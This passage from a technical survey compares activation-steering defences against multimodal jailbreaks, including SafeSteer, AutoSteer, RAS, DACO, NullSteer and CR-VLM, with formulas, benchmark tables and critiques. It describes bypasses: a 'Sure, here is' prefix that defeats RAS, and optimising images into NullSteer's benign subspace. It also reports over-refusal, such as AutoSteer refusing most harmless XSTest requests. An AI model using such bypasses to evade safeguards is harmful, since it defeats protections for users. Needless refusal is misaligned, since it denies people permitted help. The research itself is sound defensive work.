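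Gadgil and colleagues provide some evidence from text-only models, using multiple-choice questions about 13 behaviours. They measured steerability, or how quickly a model's preference for the desired answer grows with steering strength. On Qwen 1.5 14B, L2S scored 1.89 and a fixed average vector scored 1.49. When they added text to the user's message that discouraged the desired behaviour, L2S's lead shrank, with scores of 1.06 and 0.94. On Llama 2 7B, L2S kept a much larger lead with such text added, scoring 1.98 against 1.03.

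L2S performed about as well as the fixed vector on both models when tested on open-ended answers with greater safety as the only goal. The result was similar for harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench. Predicting a vector for each input seems to help little when the same behaviour suits every request.

SPO-VLM's main tests use the same three datasets that supplied its initial vector. Wu and colleagues also tested it on MM-SafetyBench, where it had a lower ASR than ASTRA on all three models. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) didn't find this advantage on newer models in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*. On LLaVA-OneVision, SPO-VLM lowered ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 36.5% to 16.3%, while ASTRA lowered it to 15.4%. On Qwen2.5-VL, SPO-VLM lowered it from 36.3% to 19.6%, and ASTRA to 15.6%. SPO-VLM did better than ASTRA by 1 to 2 percentage points on JailBreakV, another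 jailbreak benchmark.

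## SafeSteer: letting a harm classifier decide when to steer

In one L2S experiment, the network learned not to steer safe requests. SafeSteer, which Zeng and colleagues released in September 2025, decides when to steer using a separate classifier that estimates how likely each request is to be harmful. ASTRA and MARS decide by comparing an activation with the steering direction. A trained classifier can use signs of harm that lie along other directions, but it can also learn quirks of its training data. In 2026, Xinyi Zeng and colleagues published a different defence, also called SafeSteer, that works at the decoding stage.

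### Cleaning the steering vector

SafeSteer computes a new steering vector for every request. It processes the image $I$ and text $T$ as the user sent them, then again with a safety prefix $s$ that begins "As an AI assistant", and subtracts the activations at one layer:

$$v_{\text{raw}} = x(I,\, T \oplus s) - x(I,\, T).$$

The vector $v_{\text{raw}}$ contains the effect of the safety reminder on this particular request. It also contains side effects of adding a sentence to the prompt, which Zeng and colleagues treat as noise.

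To filter these out, they collected raw vectors in advance from malicious and benign requests, stacked them into a matrix $A$, and applied singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$A = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

SVD finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the vectors' total size each accounts for. The first $D$ directions form the columns of a matrix $B$ and span what the paper calls the safety subspace. Five directions worked best on LLaVA-1.5, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions.

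For a new request, SafeSteer splits the raw vector into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it. It then amplifies the first and shrinks the second:

$$v_{\text{proj}} = B B^{\top} v_{\text{raw}}, \qquad v_{\text{final}} = \gamma_{\text{amp}}\, v_{\text{proj}} + \gamma_{\text{sup}}\,(v_{\text{raw}} - v_{\text{proj}}),$$

with $\gamma_{\text{amp}} > 1$ and $0 \le \gamma_{\text{sup}} < 1$. Suppose the subspace is the first axis, the raw vector is $(3,2)$ and the factors are 1.5 and 0.5. The result is $(4.5,1)$, which lies 13 degrees from the axis instead of 34. SafeSteer later rescales the vector to length 1, so only the ratio of the two factors matters.

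The "safety subspace" contains the directions in which the prefix changes activations most. The calculation doesn't use harm labels, so some of these directions could reflect tone or format, and the name is stronger than the method justifies. The formula also doesn't subtract the average of the raw vectors before the decomposition, so if the vectors have a large component in common, the first direction will lie close to their average. The paper criticises this kind of estimate as too coarse. SafeSteer still differs from plain averaging because each request keeps its own mixture of the five directions.

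### From a risk score to a steering strength

The classifier is a small neural network that reads the last token's activations from the model's final few layers and outputs a probability $p$ that the request is malicious. Zeng and colleagues trained it with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right. The probability then sets the steering coefficient:

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\text{init}}\,(2p - 1), \qquad x' = x + \alpha\, \lVert x \rVert\, \hat v_{\text{final}}.$$

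On LLaVA-1.5, the best value of $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ was 1. With that value, SafeSteer adds a vector equal in length to the activation when $p = 1$ and adds nothing when $p = 0.5$. When $p$ is below 0.5, the coefficient is negative and SafeSteer steers away from the safety reminder. Zeng and colleagues intend this to make answers to harmless requests more informative. When the coefficient is positive, SafeSteer also turns on the safety prefix. Steering near layer 15 for the first 30 generated tokens worked best.

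Because SafeSteer's coefficient can be negative, a missed attack is more serious than it is under ASTRA or MARS, where the model behaves as if it had no defence. A harmful request with $p = 0.1$ gets a coefficient of $-0.8$, so SafeSteer pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

### Results by model and attack

The main test, on which Zeng and colleagues also retested ASTRA, used 40 requests from MM-SafetyBench's illegal-activity scenario. Each request appeared with a blank image and under seven attacks, giving 320 inputs per model. GPT-4o judged the answers. Among the attacks, VAJM, BAP and UMK use optimised adversarial inputs, and SI-Attack shuffles the text and image. The table gives ASR without and with SafeSteer.

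| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 45.0% → 7.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| FigStep | 97.5% → 5.0% | 52.5% → 10.0% | 30.0% → 5.0% |
| Query-relevant images | 92.5% → 2.5% | 17.5% → 5.0% | 25.0% → 10.0% |
| SI-Attack | 32.5% → 0.0% | 2.5% → 0.0% | 17.5% → 5.0% |
| VAJM | 50.0% → 12.5% | 5.0% → 0.0% | 5.0% → 2.5% |
| BAP | 40.0% → 2.5% | 5.0% → 0.0% | 7.5% → 0.0% |
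| UMK | 87.5% → 10.0% | 97.5% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 2.5% |
| HADES | 57.5% → 7.5% | 10.0% → 0.0% | 10.0% → 5.0% |
| Average, as printed | 62.8% → 5.9% | 25.6% → 1.8% | 24.4% → 3.7% |

The average ASR of 5.9% in the paper's summary is for LLaVA-1.5 alone, and the other two models did better. The entries in the undefended MiniGPT-4 column actually average 23.8%, so one of them is probably wrong.

SafeSteer had the lowest average on all three models. Its closest competitor on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2.5-VL was ETA (3.1% and 5.0%), which checks a finished answer and revises it if necessary. On LLaVA-1.5 the closest was ASTRA (9.7%), which did better than SafeSteer on two of the optimised attacks. ASTRA allowed one harmful answer out of 40 on VAJM and none on UMK, while SafeSteer allowed five and four. This fits with ASTRA's vectors being derived from adversarial images. SafeSteer's advantage came mainly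 from attacks that put harmful pictures or words in the image, such as HADES (7.5% against 30.0%).

SafeSteer did little harm to MM-Vet scores, which rose by 1.7 points on LLaVA-1.5 and fell by 0.3 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.1 on Qwen2.5-VL. With SafeSteer, LLaVA-1.5 took 2.05 seconds per MM-Vet answer, about 20% longer than without it, though the paper describes the added time as negligible. On the malicious requests, the time fell from 4.26 to 2.42 seconds, presumably because refusals are short. ETA took 4.27 seconds on MM-Vet and 20.45 seconds on the malicious requests.

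Zeng and colleagues also added the components to LLaVA-1.5 one at a time:

| Configuration | ASR | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.8% | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 21.2% | 9.2 |
| Prefix only when the classifier detects harm | 21.2% | 27.8 |
| Raw steering vector added | 13.4% | 28.0 |
| Vector cleaned with the subspace | 10.9% | 29.7 |
| Strength scaled by the risk score | 5.9% | 29.8 |

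The prefix, which is ordinary text, produced nearly three quarters of the reduction in ASR. The classifier made the prefix usable by restoring the MM-Vet score. Cleaning the vector, the paper's main technical idea, prevented 8 further harmful answers out of 320, and scaling the strength prevented another 16.

### How classification errors limit the defence

The ablation suggests that the classifier rarely made mistakes on these inputs. The model gave 68 harmful answers both when the prefix was always added and when the classifier decided whether to add it, and using the classifier brought the MM-Vet score to within 0.3 points of the undefended model's.

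Zeng and colleagues measured the classifier's AUROC, the probability that a random malicious input gets a higher score than a random benign one, and found values between 0.993 and 0.999 on all three models. The malicious inputs were the eight sets above and 300 examples from JailBreakV-28K, a jailbreak collection that also supplied training data. The benign inputs all came from MM-Vet. Telling a jailbreak from a question about a road sign is easy, so these scores don't show how well the classifier handles borderline requests or attacks unlike those in its training data. AUROC also measures only how the inputs are ranked, and the main results don't include the miss and false-alarm rates at $p = 0.5$, where SafeSteer changes direction.

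Those rates set a limit on what any gated defence can achieve. Let $m$ be the share of harmful requests that the gate misses, $a_{\text{steered}}$ the ASR on requests it catches and $a_{\text{missed}}$ the ASR on those it misses. Then

$$\text{ASR} = (1-m)\,a_{\text{steered}} + m\,a_{\text{missed}} \;\ge\; m\,a_{\text{missed}}.$$

When the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, and attacks succeed on 5% of the caught requests and 60% of the missed ones, the overall attack success rate (ASR) is 10.5%. Perfect steering on the caught requests would lower it only to 6%.

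False alarms limit usefulness in the same way. If the gate wrongly fires on a share $f$ of harmless requests, then

$$\text{over-refusal} = f\,r_{\text{steered}} + (1-f)\,r_{\text{unsteered}},$$

where each $r$ is the refusal rate in that group. In everyday use, harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small $f$ matters. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a gate catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It fires correctly 95 times and wrongly 999 times. Strong steering would then refuse about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped.

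### AutoSteer: what a gate misses on unfamiliar images

In *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AutoSteer's intervention with and without a gate, which allows a rough estimate of the miss rate. They trained a probe with 64 hidden units on 3,000 harmful requests from VLSafe, where the harm is in the text, and 3,000 safe counterparts.

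The probe reads one layer, which AutoSteer chooses by comparing pairs of similar sentences, one toxic and one safe. For each pair $i$, it subtracts the safe sentence's activation from the toxic one's to get $\delta_i$. The layer's score is the average cosine similarity between these differences:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\delta_i, \delta_j).$$

A high score means toxicity changes the activation in a consistent direction. This method selected layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision and layer 24 in Chameleon, a model that turns images and text into the same kind of token.

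If the probe's score reaches 0.5, AutoSteer switches on a trained matrix $W$ that changes each word's output embedding $e$ to $(I + \epsilon W)e$, where $I$ is now the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. A word's score is the dot product of its embedding with the final activation $h$, and

$$h^{\top}(I + \epsilon W)\,e = \big((I + \epsilon W^{\top})h\big)^{\top} e,$$

so this is equivalent to steering the final activation with a linear map. Training taught $W$ to favour a standard apology.

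The table compares ASR with no defence, with the matrix always on, and with the probe controlling when the matrix is on. The last three rows come from ToViLaG+, where the harmful images are violent or pornographic.

| Harmful content | LLaVA-OneVision: none | always on | gated | Chameleon: none | always on | gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe (text) | 60.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 67.8% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
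| Text only | 44.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| Image only | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% | 29.3% | 43.7% |
| Text and image | 30.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 56.1% | 9.4% | 14.3% |

The formula above gives the gate's miss rate if its misses are unrelated to whether the model would have complied. For text and image together on LLaVA-OneVision, the rate is $(9.6 - 1.2)/(30.0 - 1.2)$, or about 29%. On VLSafe, the source of the training data, it is about 4%. On Chameleon with harmful images alone, it is about 63%. Wu and colleagues found no layer of Chameleon that supported a usable probe for such images.

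Validation accuracy can mislead. In LLaVA-OneVision, probes at nearly all layers had above 98% accuracy on training and validation data, but only those at layers 16 and 20 worked when the harm was purely visual. The probes' scores also clustered near 0 and 1 even when they were wrong. One prompt that led to an unsafe answer scored 0.0007, so no sensible threshold would have caught it.

The gate didn't change accuracy on MMMU or on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. But as with JRS-Rem, such benchmarks give little evidence about false alarms.

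### RAS: using the model's own tendency to refuse

Risk-adaptive Activation Steering (RAS) adds a description of the image and a safety instruction to the request, checks whether the model starts to refuse, and uses the result to steer the model's reply to the original request. It has no trained classifier. Park and Choi presented it at a workshop in November 2025, in *Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) call it MoRAS in the later version, *Attention Misses Visual Risk*.

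SafeSteer is based on the hypothesis that VLMs attend too little to the dangerous part of an image. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" with pictures of harmless objects, such as chairs, and dangerous ones, such as firearms. Attention from the question to the object was low, and the activations for the two groups were hard to separate. A safety instruction alone didn't help. A one-sentence description of the image increased attention to the object and separated the groups better, and adding the safety instruction to the description separated them further.

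The better separation may not come from attention to the image, because the description also puts the dangerous object's name into the text. But removing the image and keeping the description made the groups harder to separate, so the image still contributed something. None of these tests changed only attention, so they don't show that weak attention causes the unsafe answers.

To measure risk, RAS generates the first three tokens of a reply to the expanded request. It compares their probability distributions $y^n$ with reference distributions $y_p^n$, computed from the average activations on 50 harmful text requests:

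$$S = \cos\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{3} \gamma^{\,n-1} y^n,\ \sum_{n=1}^{3} \gamma^{\,n-1} y_p^n\Big), \qquad r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(S - S_b)}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, the first token counts most. The baseline $S_b$ is the average similarity over 100 calibration examples, and $k$ sets how sharply the risk score $r$ rises with similarity. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $S_b$ is 0.712 and $k$ is about 16, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.03 and a similarity of 1 gives 0.99.

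RAS then returns to the original request and moves the last layer's activation towards the average refusal activation $\mu_p$ for the first three tokens:

$$x' = x + r(\mu_p - x) = (1-r)\,x + r\mu_p.$$

Setting $r = 1$ replaces the activation entirely. Because no layer follows, the effect is close to writing the opening words of a refusal and letting the model continue.

Park and colleagues compared RAS with ASTRA and AutoSteer on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same judge for all ASR figures. They tuned ASTRA's layer and strength and kept AutoSteer's original threshold. SPA-VL contains a variety of harmful requests with images, and JOOD blends harmful and harmless images.

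| Measure | No defence | ASTRA | AutoSteer | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, SPA-VL | 47.2% | 41.5% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| ASR, FigStep | 59.3% | 14.2% | 55.0% | 2.8% |
| ASR, MM-SafetyBench | 40.1% | 27.2% | 37.6% | 2.6% |
| ASR, JOOD | 51.6% | 44.7% | 18.7% | 6.4% |
| ASR, adversarial images | 43.1% | 17.4% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| MM-Vet score | 30.5 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 4.0% | 5.4% | 62.4% | 7.2% |
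| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 23.4% | 24.2% | 89.3% | 27.7% |

In these tests, AutoSteer barely helped on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, where the text is innocuous, yet it refused most of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest and OR-Bench. Both failures are what one would expect from a probe that learned harmful wording from VLSafe. However, the developers of a rival method reported these results, using a model that Wu and colleagues didn't test, and AutoSteer did much better on FigStep with LLaVA-OneVision (22.0% to 2.3%). Still, its MM-Vet score on LLaVA-1.5 fell by only 1.2 points, so a method can keep a good utility score even when its gate wrongly triggers on most borderline requests.

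Scaling the steering strength by risk made a large difference to RAS. A fixed strength of 0.75 reduced ASR on SPA-VL to 0.8%, but the MM-Vet score fell to 6.2 and ScienceQA accuracy fell from 69.5% to 3.0%. RAS takes about 1.4 minutes to prepare, compared with 36 minutes for AutoSteer and nearly eight hours for ASTRA, which has to create its adversarial images. For each request, RAS generates a description of about 26 tokens and three more tokens for the risk score.

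An attacker can target the opening words that the score depends on. When Park and colleagues appended "Answer with 'Sure, here is'" to the MM-SafetyBench prompts, ASR with RAS rose from 2.6% to 28.9%, while the undefended model's ASR rose only from 40.1% to 44.2%. RAS still had the lowest ASR of the defences tested, but it lost most of its advantage. Like ShiftDC, RAS also depends on an accurate description of the image.

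### DACO: removing harmful concepts without a gate

*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents a method, DACO, that steers without classifying the request. DACO splits each activation into many concepts and edits only those the researchers have labelled desirable or undesirable.

The split uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation $z$ from a few vectors in a large dictionary. An encoder computes a coefficient for each vector, and a decoder adds the vectors up in those proportions:

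$$c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}\, c + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1.$$

The penalty makes most coefficients zero. DACO's default version instead keeps the 64 largest. For Qwen2.5-VL, the dictionary has 14,336 vectors, called atoms.

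An autoencoder's atoms come without labels. To label them, Luo and colleagues matched about 15,000 concepts from the lexical database WordNet with over 400,000 captioned images. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each concept and initialized the autoencoder with these vectors. They used a larger VLM to rate each concept as desirable or undesirable, and labeled an atom desirable or undesirable if it was close enough to the average of the top concepts with that rating.

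If $d_i$ is an atom and $c_i$ its coefficient, the steering rule is

$$z' = z - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{undesirable}} c_i\, d_i + \gamma \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{desirable}} d_i.$$

The first sum adapts to the input because an absent undesirable concept has a coefficient of zero, so DACO removes nothing for it. The second sum is the same for every input, so this half of DACO steers with fixed strength. Raising $\gamma$ made answers safer but lowered MMMU accuracy.

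The safety scores below come from the classifier Qwen3Guard, with 1 point for a safe answer and half a point for a controversial one. The table shows averages without and with DACO, with safety scores as percentages.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV-28K | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 → 98.4 | 54.3 → 84.1 | 54.6 → 52.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.9 → 99.5 | 20.3 → 80.3 | 34.6 → 33.1 |
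| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.9 → 98.7 | 64.9 → 97.0 | 66.3 → 62.0 |

SafeSteer lowered MMMU accuracy on every model, by up to 4.3 points, and increased the time to generate each token by 14.6% on Qwen2.5-VL. On MOSSBench, which tests harmless requests with images that might look risky, over-refusal rose only from 9% to 11%, whereas a safety prompt resulted in 22%.

DACO does not depend on a gate's single yes-or-no decision, but a wrongly labelled atom affects every request that activates it. Loosening the labelling threshold too far brought in irrelevant atoms and made the model less safe and less accurate. Even a correctly labelled atom can cause problems, because harmless requests can need the same concepts as harmful ones, such as violence when a history teacher asks about a battle photograph.

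## NullSteer: protecting benign inputs by null-space projection

NullSteer tries to avoid false alarms without a gate or labelled concepts. It uses a matrix that turns each activation into its own steering vector but is constructed to map a chosen set of benign activations to zero. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* introduced it in March 2026 and appeared at CVPR that June. The idea comes from a defence for text models, *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025). SafeSteer (Zeng and colleagues) also uses a subspace, but to clean the steering vector, not to decide which inputs the vector affects.

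### Building the projector

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix turns into zero. To use this for steering, Zhu and colleagues collect activations from harmless image-text pairs and write them as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. For any vector $u$, the product $H_b^\top u$ lists the dot products of $u$ with each benign activation. If all of them are zero, $u$ is perpendicular to every benign activation in the sample. These vectors form what the paper calls the null space of $H_b$:

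$$\text{Null}(H_b) = \{u : H_b^\top u = 0\}.$$

The benign subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding the sampled activations. Any activation is the sum of a part in this subspace and a part in the null space.

To find the null space, the method uses the square matrix $H_b H_b^\top$, whose size doesn't grow with the number of samples. For a vector $u$ of length 1,

$$u^\top H_b H_b^\top u = \lVert H_b^\top u \rVert^2.$$

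This measures how far the benign activations extend along $u$ in total, and it is zero only if $u$ is in the null space. The eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue gives this total for its direction. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero therefore span the null space. With these as the columns of $U_0$, the projector is

$$P = U_0 U_0^\top, \qquad P x_b = U_0\,(U_0^\top x_b) = 0$$

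for every benign activation $x_b$ in the sample. For other activations, $P$ keeps the part in the null space and deletes the rest.

### Learning what to add

NullSteer applies a learned matrix $M$ after the projector:

$$x' = x + \lambda\, M P x.$$

For a sampled benign activation, $Px$ is zero, so the rule adds nothing whatever $M$ is. The same holds for any sum of scaled benign activations. For harmful inputs, $M$ should turn what remains after projection into a push towards refusal. If $H_m$ holds harmful activations and $R$ the refusal targets, training minimises

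$$\lVert MPH_m - R\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert MP\rVert^2 + \beta \lVert MPH_m - V\rVert^2.$$

The first term fits the refusal targets and the second discourages large corrections. The columns of $V$ in the third term are activation differences between full and masked images, as in ASTRA, so they point towards compliance.

The third term has the wrong sign. It pulls the added vector *towards* $V$, although the paper describes the term as suppressing harmful directions. ASTRA also subtracts the same kind of vector. Replacing $V$ with $-V$ would fix this. The experiments presumably used a working version, because training without the refusal term still gave a low attack success rate (ASR).

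The paper's formula for the best $M$ also contains a slip. Setting the derivative of the printed objective to zero gives

$$M = (R + \beta V)\,H_m^\top P\,\big((1+\beta)\,P H_m H_m^\top P + \alpha P\big)^{+},$$

where $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The paper instead leaves the first term in the brackets unscaled and adds $\beta$ to $\alpha$. This matters less than the sign, because it changes only the overall size of $M$ and the strength of the penalty, both of which researchers tune anyway.

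### An example in three dimensions

Suppose again that a model refuses when the first coordinate is above 2. Two benign activations, $(1,2,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$, span the first two axes:

$$H_b H_b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only direction with eigenvalue zero is the third axis, so $P$ keeps the third coordinate and deletes the other two. A harmful request at $(1,1,2)$ becomes $(0,0,2)$. Let $M$ turn this into the refusal vector $(3,0,0)$, which means adding 1.5 to the first coordinate for each unit of the third. With $\lambda = 1$, the rule has these effects:

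| Input | Activation | Vector added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled harmless request | $(1,2,0)$ | $(0,0,0)$ | answers |
| Harmful request from training | $(1,1,2)$ | $(3,0,0)$ | refuses |
| New harmless image, slightly different | $(1,2,0.2)$ | $(0.3,0,0)$ | answers |
| New harmless image, very different | $(1,2,1)$ | $(1.5,0,0)$ | refuses wrongly |
| Harmful request inside the benign plane | $(1.5,1,0)$ | $(0,0,0)$ | answers |
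| Harmful request on the other side | $(1,1,-2)$ | $(-3,0,0)$ | answers |

The refusal vector lies inside the benign plane. The projector limits which inputs trigger steering but does not constrain the steering direction. The paper's conclusion, however, describes the steering itself as orthogonal to benign activations.

In the last row, the steering pushes a harmful request away from refusal. This can happen because the rule is linear, so reversing the component outside the plane reverses the correction. ASTRA and MARS avoid this by setting negative values to zero.

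### How far the guarantee reaches

Null-space projection protects inputs whose activations lie in the span of the benign sample. A new photograph, chart or screenshot has no such protection unless its activation also lies in that span. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of editing activations, states the same condition for AlphaSteer's guarantee.

A larger sample covers more inputs, but benign activations then vary at least a little in almost every direction, so few or no eigenvalues are exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts and treated the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero, which protected 1,638 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B. Benign test prompts had between 95.9% and 99.3% of their squared length inside the protected subspace, depending on the layer. An activation with 4.1% of its squared length outside the subspace still has a component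 there about 20% as long as the whole activation.

Tests on seven text jailbreaks show that the choice of cutoff trades safety against usefulness. XSTest measures the share of harmless requests that the model answers, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Eigenvalues treated as zero | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.4% | 92.4% | 81% |
| 10% | 81.8% | 92.8% | 81% |
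| 60% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| 90% | 97.9% | 88.4% | 78% |
| 99% | 98.8% | 78.0% | 33% |

Sample size mattered too. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 91.2% to 58%.

Zhu and colleagues found that NullSteer's utility stopped improving at about eight benign samples, which is hard to explain given the results above. Eight activations span at most eight dimensions out of several thousand, so the guarantee covers almost no new input. Even when AlphaSteer protected about 41 dimensions, at its 99% setting, Llama's mathematics score collapsed.

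Something other than the guarantee must therefore preserve most of NullSteer's utility. The projector may be re-centring the activations. ASTRA and MARS both had to remove a large component that activations share, and a few benign samples may be enough to capture it. The learned matrix also responds only to directions present in its 96 harmful training examples. Finally, NullSteer steers one layer, whereas AlphaSteer steers several.

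Protection can extend to unfamiliar topics if their activations overlap with those of the benign sample. When Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from the benign data, Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84% and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 95% to 91%. But *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a competing method, found that AlphaSteer reduced performance, most clearly on the same Qwen model. Zhu and colleagues don't report an equivalent test with unfamiliar kinds of image.

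The guarantee also does not ensure that the model refuses harmful requests. If a harmful request's activations lie in the benign subspace, it gets no steering, and an attacker who knows the subspace could optimise an image to put them there.

### Results on the ASTRA tests

Zhu and colleagues used the same three models, steering layers and kinds of adversarial-image test as ASTRA. The figures are again averages over the four perturbation strengths.

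| Model and measure | No defence | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B, ASR | 48.6% | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ASR | 71.5% | 11.2% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, ASR | 54.3% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, toxicity | 48.8% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, toxicity | 52.8% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, toxicity | 84.8% | 34.8% | 31.5% |

NullSteer greatly reduces harmful answers, but its lead over ASTRA is small. The abstract's "over 15%" reduction in attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 matches the relative improvement over ASTRA, from 11.7% to 9.8%, or about two answers in 110. The undefended and ASTRA figures match those that Wang and colleagues published, so the paper probably compares new runs of NullSteer with older results. Because the models sampled their replies at random, a difference this small could be noise.

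Like ASTRA, NullSteer defends poorly against typographic images when its steering vectors come from adversarial images. On Qwen2-VL, these vectors lowered ASR only from 38.8% to 32.5%, compared with 33.8% for ASTRA. Typographic inputs pair innocuous text with an image of ordinary-looking words, so their activations may lie close to those of benign inputs.

Utility hardly changed:

| Model | MM-Vet | MMBench | XSTest |
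|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 19.4 → 21.1 | 35.9 → 36.3 | 87.6% → 87.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.6 → 31.2 | 72.9 → 73.6 | 98.0% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 49.1 → 49.0 | 78.0 → 78.8 | 73.6% → 74.5% |

These scores are good, but ASTRA scored within about a point of them without a null-space constraint. As with ASTRA, the XSTest result does not measure refusals caused by images.

The ablations don't isolate the effect of the constraint either. On MiniGPT-4 under the strongest attack, the full objective gave an ASR of 7.3%. Leaving out the third term gave 8.4%, and leaving out the refusal term gave 8.6%, so either term works almost as well without the other. The row with no training terms should match the undefended model, but its ASR is 34.6% instead of 53.6%. No row removes the projector while keeping the learned matrix, which would be the most direct test of the paper's main idea.

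### CR-VLM: choosing what to refuse

NullSteer protects inputs that resemble its benign sample. An operator may want a different boundary, for example for a school tutor that should answer biology questions and decline everything else. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed CR-VLM, which learns such a boundary from examples of in-scope and out-of-scope requests.

The researchers first needed a refusal vector from models that often ignore instructions to refuse. They used teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a reply it didn't write. They appended a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry,", to each out-of-scope request and compared the activations with and without it:

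$$s = \operatorname{mean}\, x(\text{request} + \text{refusal}) - \operatorname{mean}\, x(\text{request}).$$

This guarantees that the model processes a refusal. But the subtraction also keeps the effect of starting any reply. The L2S targets avoid part of this problem by comparing two alternative replies.

A small network then learns to produce the change from the activation alone. It has one part that predicts an update $\Delta(x)$ and another that predicts a gate $\rho(x)$ between 0 and 1:

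$$x' = x + a\,\rho(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

where $a$ is a learned scale. For out-of-scope requests, training moves $x'$ towards $x + \lambda s$. For in-scope requests, it keeps $x'$ close to $x$ and pushes the gate towards 0. A further penalty, the squared cosine between the average updates for the two groups, encourages them to be perpendicular.

This network is nonlinear, so unlike NullSteer's matrix, it can separate two groups that occupy the same subspace, but it comes with no guarantee for either group.

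Yang and colleagues trained on 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope questions from ScienceQA or MMMU and tested on the same number of new ones. The table shows human-judged refusal rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column shows how often it refused in-scope questions when trained without the perpendicularity penalty.

| Subject in scope | Out of scope: fine-tuning | Out of scope: CR-VLM | In scope: CR-VLM | In scope: no penalty |
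|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (ScienceQA) | 54.0% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 97.0% |
| Physics (ScienceQA) | 9.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 89.5% |
| Geography (ScienceQA) | 64.0% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Mathematics (MMMU) | 23.5% | 97.0% | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Art theory (MMMU) | 92.0% | 97.5% | 1.5% | 91.0% |
| Geography (MMMU) | 32.5% | 93.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

With CR-VLM, all four models tested refused between 79.5% and 99.5% of out-of-scope questions and at most 10.5% of in-scope ones. A system prompt stating the restriction produced almost no refusals on ScienceQA. Fine-tuning produced more out-of-scope refusals than CR-VLM only on InstructBLIP, where it also made the model refuse up to 46.5% of in-scope questions.

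Without the perpendicularity penalty, the model refused nearly everything. This effect is surprisingly large because the penalty alone doesn't protect in-scope requests, since two perpendicular updates can both be large. The gate and the term that keeps $x'$ close to $x$ should provide that protection.

CR-VLM also has a loss meant to keep the text from outweighing the image. The method computes how activations change between in-scope images and out-of-scope images followed by a refusal, with no question in either case. It then trains the network so that its own activation changes point in a similar direction. In tests on images with blank text, models trained with this loss leaned more towards refusal words, but the effect on the activations was modest. On ScienceQA biology, the cosine similarity with an image-only reference rose from −0.021 to 0.019, and the highest value for any subject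 was 0.252.

The scopes in these tests are school subjects, which can usually be identified from a question's wording. Yang and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, jailbreaks or several restrictions at once. Their results show that steering can enforce an operator's choice of topic, but not that it can enforce a safety policy when only the image reveals a violation.

### Removing harmful directions instead

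Fu and colleagues reverse NullSteer's use of projection. Their method, CARE, finds directions in which harmful activations vary much more than benign ones and removes those directions from every input. If $C_m$ and $C_b$ are the covariance matrices of the harmful and benign activations, the directions $u$ solve

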